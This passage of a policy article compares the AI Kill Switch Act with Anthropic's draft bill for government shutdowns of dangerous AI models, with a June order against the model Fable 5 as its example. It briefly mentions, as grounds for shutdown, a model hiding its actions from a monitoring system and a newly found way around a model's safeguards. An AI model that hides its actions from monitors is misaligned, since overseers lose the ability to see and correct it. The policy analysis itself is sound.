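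The risk of abuse is a more serious objection, because a technically better switch would increase it. R Street notes that the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models.

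The order may still not have been a punishment, since one of Anthropic's own investors had raised the alarm. But outsiders had no good way to tell, because officials published neither their evidence nor a standard that would apply to the next company.

Each use of the switch may also push foreign customers away from American providers, which is a reason to save it for real emergencies. According to Bracy, the European Commission was already encouraging a move away from those providers before the June order.

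### Should a judge have to agree first?

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should pass a law on dangerous AI models, with meaningful standards and a defined process, so that officials would not have to stretch IEEPA or ECRA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the June order. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

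The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown without asking a judge, while a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require a court finding first. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describe the draft bill's terms.

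| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A judge in Washington, D.C. |
| **What would justify a shutdown** | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or interference with a shutdown | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
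| **When a court gets involved** | Afterwards, if the company files within 60 days | Beforehand |
| **Reporting deadline** | 15 days, for the company | 72 hours after finishing an assessment, for independent evaluators who find an imminent risk |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company would have to confirm the shutdown as soon as practicable, and officials would have to verify it through an audit, an inspection or technical data. IEEPA has no equivalent verification requirement.

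The bill's main weakness in an emergency is that officials would have to wait for an incident before acting. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include a model that hides its actions from a monitoring system, but it might not cover a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, so the June order might have been unlawful under this bill. The bill also lets only the company challenge an order, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal route.

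Anthropic's draft bill would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but only with enough evidence to persuade a judge. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft, and the company said it would rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in making such orders harder to issue, because it was the target of one four months earlier.

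How much time a court would add depends on the evidence. Judges can rule within hours, and one halted the WeChat ban over a weekend. But if the parties disagreed about what a model could do, as Anthropic and the government did in June, a judge might want to hear from experts, which could take several days while the model kept running.

Congress could avoid most of this delay by letting officials act first and requiring a judge's approval soon afterwards. In emergencies, American surveillance law already lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days. An AI law could set a shorter limit, for example by making a shutdown order expire after 72 hours unless a judge found that the danger met the legal standard.

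Under that rule, Anthropic would still have had to switch off Fable 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June. But by late Monday afternoon the government would have had to either show a judge its evidence or let Anthropic switch the model back on, and Legion would not have needed to spend 11 days preparing a lawsuit.

A judge might still defer to the government on national security, or review evidence the company isn't able to see. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before new members take office in January 2027, but the bill was still in committee in late November 2026.
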